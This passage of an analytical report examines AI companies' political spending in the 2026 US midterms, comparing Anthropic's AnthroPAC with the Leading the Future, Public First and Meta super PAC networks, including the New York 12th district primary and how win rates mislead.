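Anthropic can partly answer this doubt by pointing to Public First Action, which received $40 million, most of the company's own political money. Anthropic describes the group as nonpartisan and says it works with "Republicans, Democrats, and Independents" who are serious about AI safeguards. The group's founders come from both parties, and its network has a super PAC for each party.

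By July 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC had received about $15.4 million and Defending Our Values PAC, the Republican arm, about $7.9 million, according to Citation Needed. The Republican arm had about a third of the two super PACs' money, which is far from an even split but much more than a token amount.

Public First Action also tries to persuade Republicans directly. On July 17 it announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic announced its second $20 million gift four days later. The company's conditions would let its money fund such a project if the project stayed out of elections, but whether its money funded this one is not public.

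The project is good evidence that Public First Action takes Republicans seriously as possible allies, but not that it supports the Republican Party's program, since the project aims to win Republicans over to a position that many of their leaders reject. A Republican who wants Congress to override state AI laws without new federal safeguards would reasonably see the project as opposition, even if everyone working on it were a Republican.

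### Giving to both parties' incumbents

AnthroPAC gave almost entirely to sitting members of Congress, which is common in the industry. Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that AI-related PACs usually support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Such donations help members of both parties keep their seats but do little to advance either party's aims or change the balance between them.

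Supporting incumbents can also produce an even split without any political sympathy. Republicans won about 51 percent of the seats in the Congress that sat during the campaign, and they made up 53 percent of AnthroPAC's recipients and received 52 percent of its money for candidates. Choosing members at random would probably have produced a similar split. AnthroPAC instead favored leaders and members of certain committees, but the even totals alone don't show that it made any special effort to be fair.

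The April reports described support for candidates of both parties whose views fit Anthropic's interests. This is possible because those interests, such as export controls, do not follow party lines closely. It is a more modest goal than supporting both parties' aims, which would be unreasonable to expect of a company PAC because the parties want incompatible things on many subjects.

Anthropic uses "both parties" in a similar sense in its plans for 2028. It is offering to talk to candidates from either party, but it has a definite view of what they should conclude. It wants them to understand AI and "the case for governing it well", in the words that Forlini quotes.

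AnthroPAC's totals do not include every form of political help. On September 23, an Anthropic lobbyist co-hosted a private fundraiser in Washington for Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska against the Republican incumbent, Pete Ricketts. The next day, Osborn said he would "never" accept contributions from AI companies and accused Ricketts of being a shill for Anthropic, according to *Dan Osborn Pledged To 'Never' Accept Contributions From AI Donors* (Kerr, 2026). The fundraiser shows that people who lobby for Anthropic may work to unseat a Republican senator, though it does not establish that the company asked for it. Osborn's accusation suggests that, because AI is unpopular among voters, an opponent can use an AI company's support against a candidate of either party.

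## AnthroPAC beside the AI industry's election spending

AnthroPAC accounted for very little of what AI companies and their backers spent on the 2026 midterms. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, a figure from Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. AnthroPAC had spent $321,669 by mid-October, about 0.4 percent of that total.

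Super PACs sometimes spent more in a day than AnthroPAC had raised by mid-October. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, lists one $499,907 purchase of television and streaming advertising for Ben McAdams, a Democratic House candidate in Utah.

### The main networks

Leading the Future, the largest of the AI political networks, supports light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network's lead super PAC has raised $75.1 million, and all but about $100,000 of that came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them.

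The lead super PAC passes its money to affiliates that buy the advertising. Think Big works in Democratic races, and American Mission supports Republicans. Building the Future, which supports candidates who favor data centers, began advertising in mid-October. A nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to disclose its donors.

The affiliates spent $37.6 million in 50 races, not counting the nonprofit's issue campaigns. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and 22 percent opposed a single Democrat, Alex Bores of New York. Bloomberg Government had reported in February that the network planned to spend $125 million during the year. Stan reported that the network still had just over $20 million at the end.

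Leading the Future copied its design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as collecting a very large fund, spending some of it on friendly candidates in both parties, and using the rest to punish opponents.

The Public First network, which Anthropic and its employees support, wants stricter rules. Citation Needed's *Public First* puts the network's spending at $23.3 million across 14 races, up to late October. More than half, $13.2 million, supported Bores. That race makes the network's overall spending look far more Democratic than its spending in the other races, where about $6.5 million supported Republicans and $2.4 million supported Democrats.

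Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then. The nonprofit also became the main funder of the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. It gave the super PAC $15.4 million, about three quarters of what the PAC had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, that $15.4 million came from other donors.

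Meta set up its own super PACs. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* describes four: Forge the Future, for state races in Texas; Making Our Tomorrow, for state races in Illinois; American Tech Excellence, with $45 million; and META California, with $20 million. In June, the two largest were dormant, and the four had together spent only $1.9 million.

By August, more than $20 million in AI industry money had gone to state races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to Tech Oversight Project figures reported by Arizona Capitol Times (2026). These companies have reason to spend at the state level. Congress has not settled how to regulate AI, so state legislatures write most of the AI laws the companies have to follow, and state races usually cost much less to contest than federal ones.

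| | Raised | Spent | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | At least $75 million | $37.6 million | 50 federal races |
| Public First network | More than $80 million by June, including its nonprofit | $23.3 million by late October | 14 federal races |
| Meta's super PACs | At least $65 million | $1.9 million by June | Mostly state races |
| AnthroPAC | $403,937 | $321,669 by mid-October | Gifts to 81 candidates and 20 committees |

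### Spent, raised or pledged?

*Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026) followed 17 committees and counted just over $54 million in spending by June 12. When Anthropic registered AnthroPAC two months earlier, in April, some reports put the AI industry's midterm spending at $185 million and others at $300 million, but both figures must be more than the industry had spent on races by then.

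*I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* describes the $185 million as money that AI companies and their investors had put into the midterms through competing PACs. The committees had not yet spent much of it.

The $300 million total reported in April very likely included money that had been promised but not yet raised. The 17 committees had raised just over $237 million by June, so the April total must have counted money not yet received or other kinds of political giving. Announced plans alone could produce such a figure. According to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026), Leading the Future had announced $140 million, Meta's two largest committees had $65 million, and a newer group, Innovation Council Action, planned to spend roughly $100 million. These add up to $305 million, though the reports may have reached their total another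 way.

Leading the Future announced a much larger total than its super PAC's filings show. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the announced $140 million, which covered the super PAC and its affiliated groups. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) shows that the lead super PAC had raised $75.5 million by March 31. The other $64 million or so could be pledges or money for the nonprofit, whose receipts are not public.

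Later totals differ for similar reasons.

| Amount | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $54 million | June 12 | Spending by 17 committees |
| $237 million | June 12 | Money raised by the same committees |
| $55.5 million | August | Spending by AI-focused PACs in federal races |
| $107 million | August | Money those PACs had raised |
| $79 million | November 5 | Super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
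| $207 million | Undated | Gifts from AI industry sources to 851 federal recipients |

The last figure, from Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, is a poor guide to the midterms because it includes $42 million for President Trump, who was not on the ballot, and $23.8 million for Fairshake, which campaigns on cryptocurrency.

Transfers between committees can also inflate a total. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists $25 million in receipts, of which $24.5 million came from Leading the Future. Adding up what each committee raised counts that money twice. Advertising totals avoid this problem, so they are the better measure of a network's activity in an election.

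### The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district

The two networks fought each other in New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the winner of the June 23 primary was almost certain to replace him. According to Sledge's analysis of FEC records, the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, including $21.3 million on Bores.

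Bores, a state assemblymember, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI models. The other leading candidate, fellow assemblymember Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored it. The field also included Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, and George Conway, a former Republican known for opposing Trump.

#### What the advertisements said

Think Big began attacking Bores in January, five months before the vote. Its advertisements tied him to ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, which was deeply unpopular with the district's voters (City & State, 2026). Bores once worked for Palantir, a software company that supplies the agency. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a backer of Leading the Future, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

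The network opposed Bores for supporting AI regulation but attacked him over immigration, presumably because Manhattan Democrats were unlikely to turn against a candidate for wanting to regulate technology companies. It did much the same in Texas, where American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" in an advertisement that did not mention AI.

Bores's supporters did make AI the subject of their advertisements, which presented him as standing up to Big Tech and accused right-wing billionaires of trying to buy the seat. A spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC told The New Republic, in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, that candidates who champion AI safeguards "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech". Bores's campaign thanked Think Big for drawing attention to the issue.

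#### What each side spent

In the last weeks of a campaign, super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two, so the filings show how the spending grew. The June 4 figures come from Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, and the June 10 figures come from the committees' own reports, including Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026).

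| Super PAC | Position on Bores | By June 4 | By June 10 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against | $4.17 million | $6.47 million | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $3.01 million | $3.90 million | $13.2 million or $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | For | $1.90 million | | At least $1.90 million |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.58 million | | At least $0.58 million |

Trackers agree on Think Big's total but differ on Jobs and Democracy PAC's. Citation Needed gives $13.2 million and Transformer gives $15.03 million. Sledge's separate analysis supports the lower figure. It gives a combined total of $21.3 million for both networks, which leaves about $13.1 million after subtracting Think Big's share.

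Repeated entries may explain the gap. Citation Needed's list shows several digital advertising purchases by Jobs and Democracy PAC on June 15, each for $294,142. They may be separate purchases, or the committee may have reported one purchase more than once. Six such entries would account for nearly all the gap.

On either figure, Bores's side spent about twice as much as Think Big, but spent most of it late. Think Big had spent half its total by June 4. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported more than two thirds of its spending in the last two weeks, when Think Big had already been describing Bores to voters for months.

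The filings are less informative about who received the money. Think Big's June 10 report lists a Nevada company, Lantern Production Consultants, as the payee for advertising in both New York and Utah. In May, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were concealing whom they were really paying. The commission could not act on the complaint because it had no quorum.

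#### What did Bores's defeat show?

Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop Bores, and he lost, coming a close second to Lasher. But Lasher had co-sponsored the law that made Bores a target and had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's next member will probably vote on AI regulation much as Bores would have.

Leading the Future's spokespeople were silent about the result, according to a news story republished by Encode, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation. The story also quoted a person familiar with the network's strategy who thought it unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. The spending data are consistent with that view, since practically all of the network's negative spending in the cycle was against Bores.

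White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs attacking Bores mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. The message from the New York race was mixed. Writing an AI safety law can bring $8 million in hostile advertising but even more money in support, and co-sponsoring one did not stop Lasher from winning.

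Public First did not get what it wanted either, although the pro-regulation side outspent its opponents two to one. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Fortune that this side had wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation.

The result can't show how much the advertising changed the vote. The two campaigns may have largely canceled each other out, or Bores may have needed the support just to stay level with Lasher. Nobody knows how he would have done without either campaign, and voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

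### Why win rates mislead

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to a CNBC article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Two were still awaiting their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. Public First Action had supported candidates in 11 races, and all of them except Bores had won.

These numbers are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because a network can choose candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examined this problem using Fairshake's figures. A Fairshake spokesman claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed losing candidates.

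White sorts races by their ratings from the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan election forecaster, as of about two weeks before the election. White counts races rated a toss-up or leaning to one party as competitive, and for the rest asks whether the money backed the favorite. Citation Needed's *Elections* also marks whether the industry achieved its goal in each race, meaning that a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost.

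The super PACs' success rate depends heavily on whether one counts races or dollars. In White's *Election results*, which covers both crypto and AI money, super PACs achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their primary money was spent on the winning side. Counting races gives a small amount of advertising for a safe incumbent the same weight as an $8 million campaign.

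The "goal achieved" test also has a weakness, because it counts Bores's defeat in the New York primary as a success for Leading the Future even though the winner had supported the same AI law.

Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted that early primary wins in Texas and North Carolina allowed Leading the Future to claim success and served as a warning to other candidates. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often" in Illinois. Much of the money spent on losing efforts there came from crypto, since Jackson was the only candidate backed by Leading the Future who lost.

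### The networks' results on November 3

Few AI-funded candidates faced serious competition in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The network's largest spending in a competitive race was the $5.2 million it spent over the year supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

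The Public First network did better in its main contest against a Republican, in which Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $600,000 opposing Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, one of the three candidates Anthropic's employees had favored most. But in Alabama's 2nd district, the network had spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win the primary, and he lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Shomari Figures.

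A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. All four lost, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

That article's headline result was that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This doesn't show how effective AI money was, because about $170 million of the roughly $250 million the two industries spent came from crypto, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race alone.

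The national swing to the Democrats explains much of the rest. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and that half of Leading the Future's spending had supported Republicans. A network that leaned Republican was bound to do badly in close races, whatever voters thought of AI.

Voters' opinion of AI may have made it worse. Stan reported that they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 races for federal office or governor in which campaigns advertised about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against the industry and has an interest in saying the message wins votes. Still, campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, so the increase is good evidence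 that many strategists expected this one to work.

AnthroPAC could also claim a high win rate, since many of its recipients were safe incumbents. But at least three recipients lost, all Republicans: Senator Jon Husted of Ohio and Representatives Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Zach Nunn of Iowa. Don Davis, the North Carolina Democrat, kept his seat.

### AnthroPAC and other company PACs

AnthroPAC is legally the same kind of committee as the company PACs of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Those PACs are older, which gave them two advantages in 2026. They already had multicandidate status, so they could give candidates up to the higher limit throughout the campaign, and they could raise money for the full two-year election cycle.

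AnthroPAC might therefore raise more in a normal cycle than it has so far. If it raised as much in each of the next two years as it did in roughly its first six months, it would have about $800,000 for the 2028 elections. It would still be far smaller than any of the networks.

Meta has both a company PAC and super PACs, so it can be unclear which one a headline about "Meta's PAC" means. OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future can also be confusing, because the $25 million that links them was the Brockmans' personal money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

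AnthroPAC also provided only a small share of the direct contributions its recipients received from the AI industry. Citation Needed lists what AI companies and executives gave to candidates in races without super PAC money, and six of those candidates were on AnthroPAC's list.

| Candidate | From tracked AI industry donors | From AnthroPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Nunn, Republican, Iowa | $146,751 | $2,500 |
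| Tom Cotton, Republican, Arkansas | $104,434 | $2,500 |
| Katherine Clark, Democrat, Massachusetts | $96,000 | $3,500 |
| Sam Liccardo, Democrat, California | $93,500 | $2,000 |
| Ben Ray Luján, Democrat, New Mexico | $89,050 | $3,500 |
| Ashley Moody, Republican, Florida | $77,025 | $2,000 |

AnthroPAC's $16,000 equals 2.6 percent of the $606,760 that these six received. The six include a Senate committee chair and the second-ranking House Democrat, so AnthroPAC's share was probably larger for less prominent members. But a politician with this many industry donors would have little reason to remember one $2,500 check.

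### What can a small PAC do that a super PAC cannot?

A candidate can decline a check from AnthroPAC, and a campaign controls how it spends any company PAC money it accepts. But a candidate cannot stop a super PAC from advertising, and the help can be unwelcome. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. When she was then running against Davis for the November election, an advertisement attacked her for having an AI super PAC's support.

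Small gifts can also reach many more politicians. Think Big supported 16 Democrats, and the least it spent on any of them was $288,114, for Marilyn Strickland of Washington, which is more than AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates combined. AnthroPAC could also give to the 18 senators who were not on the ballot, while a super PAC would have had no election in which to advertise for them.

A company PAC does not have to take sides in the AI industry's quarrel. Several of AnthroPAC's recipients also had support from super PACs, in some cases from the network that Anthropic's allies were fighting.

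| Candidate | From AnthroPAC | Super PAC support | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Letlow, Republican, Louisiana | $1,000 | $1.2 million | Leading the Future |
| Robert Menendez, Democrat, New Jersey | $1,500 | $638,280 | Leading the Future |
| Jimmy Panetta, Democrat, California | $1,500 | $599,280 | Leading the Future |
| Kevin Hern, Republican, Oklahoma | $1,000 | $808,300 | Public First |
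| Pete Ricketts, Republican, Nebraska | $2,000 | $263,000 | Public First |

AnthroPAC's board evidently did not rule out politicians whom Leading the Future supported. A committee that wants a hearing from Congress has good reason to include them, because they will vote on preemption too. But the super PACs spent about 500 times as much on these five as AnthroPAC did, so if any of them felt grateful to one side of the AI industry, AnthroPAC was probably not the reason.

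White argues that much of Fairshake's influence in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its money, and Leading the Future tried to create the same fear by attacking Bores. AnthroPAC cannot threaten lawmakers this way, because none would change a vote to avoid losing a $3,500 contribution.

Even a super PAC about AnthroPAC's size can concentrate its money in a way AnthroPAC legally cannot. Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had nearly $400,000 in the bank at midyear, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It later spent $612,000 against Buckhout, and Davis won. AnthroPAC also supported Davis and gave him $1,250.

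AnthroPAC, however, did not need its recipients' party to win. When Democrats took control of Congress, the senior Democrat on each committee was next in line to chair it. AnthroPAC had given to nine of the eleven senior Democrats on the committees that matter most to Anthropic. Those nine gifts totaled $24,000, less than a twentieth of what Think Big spent on its single advertising purchase for McAdams.
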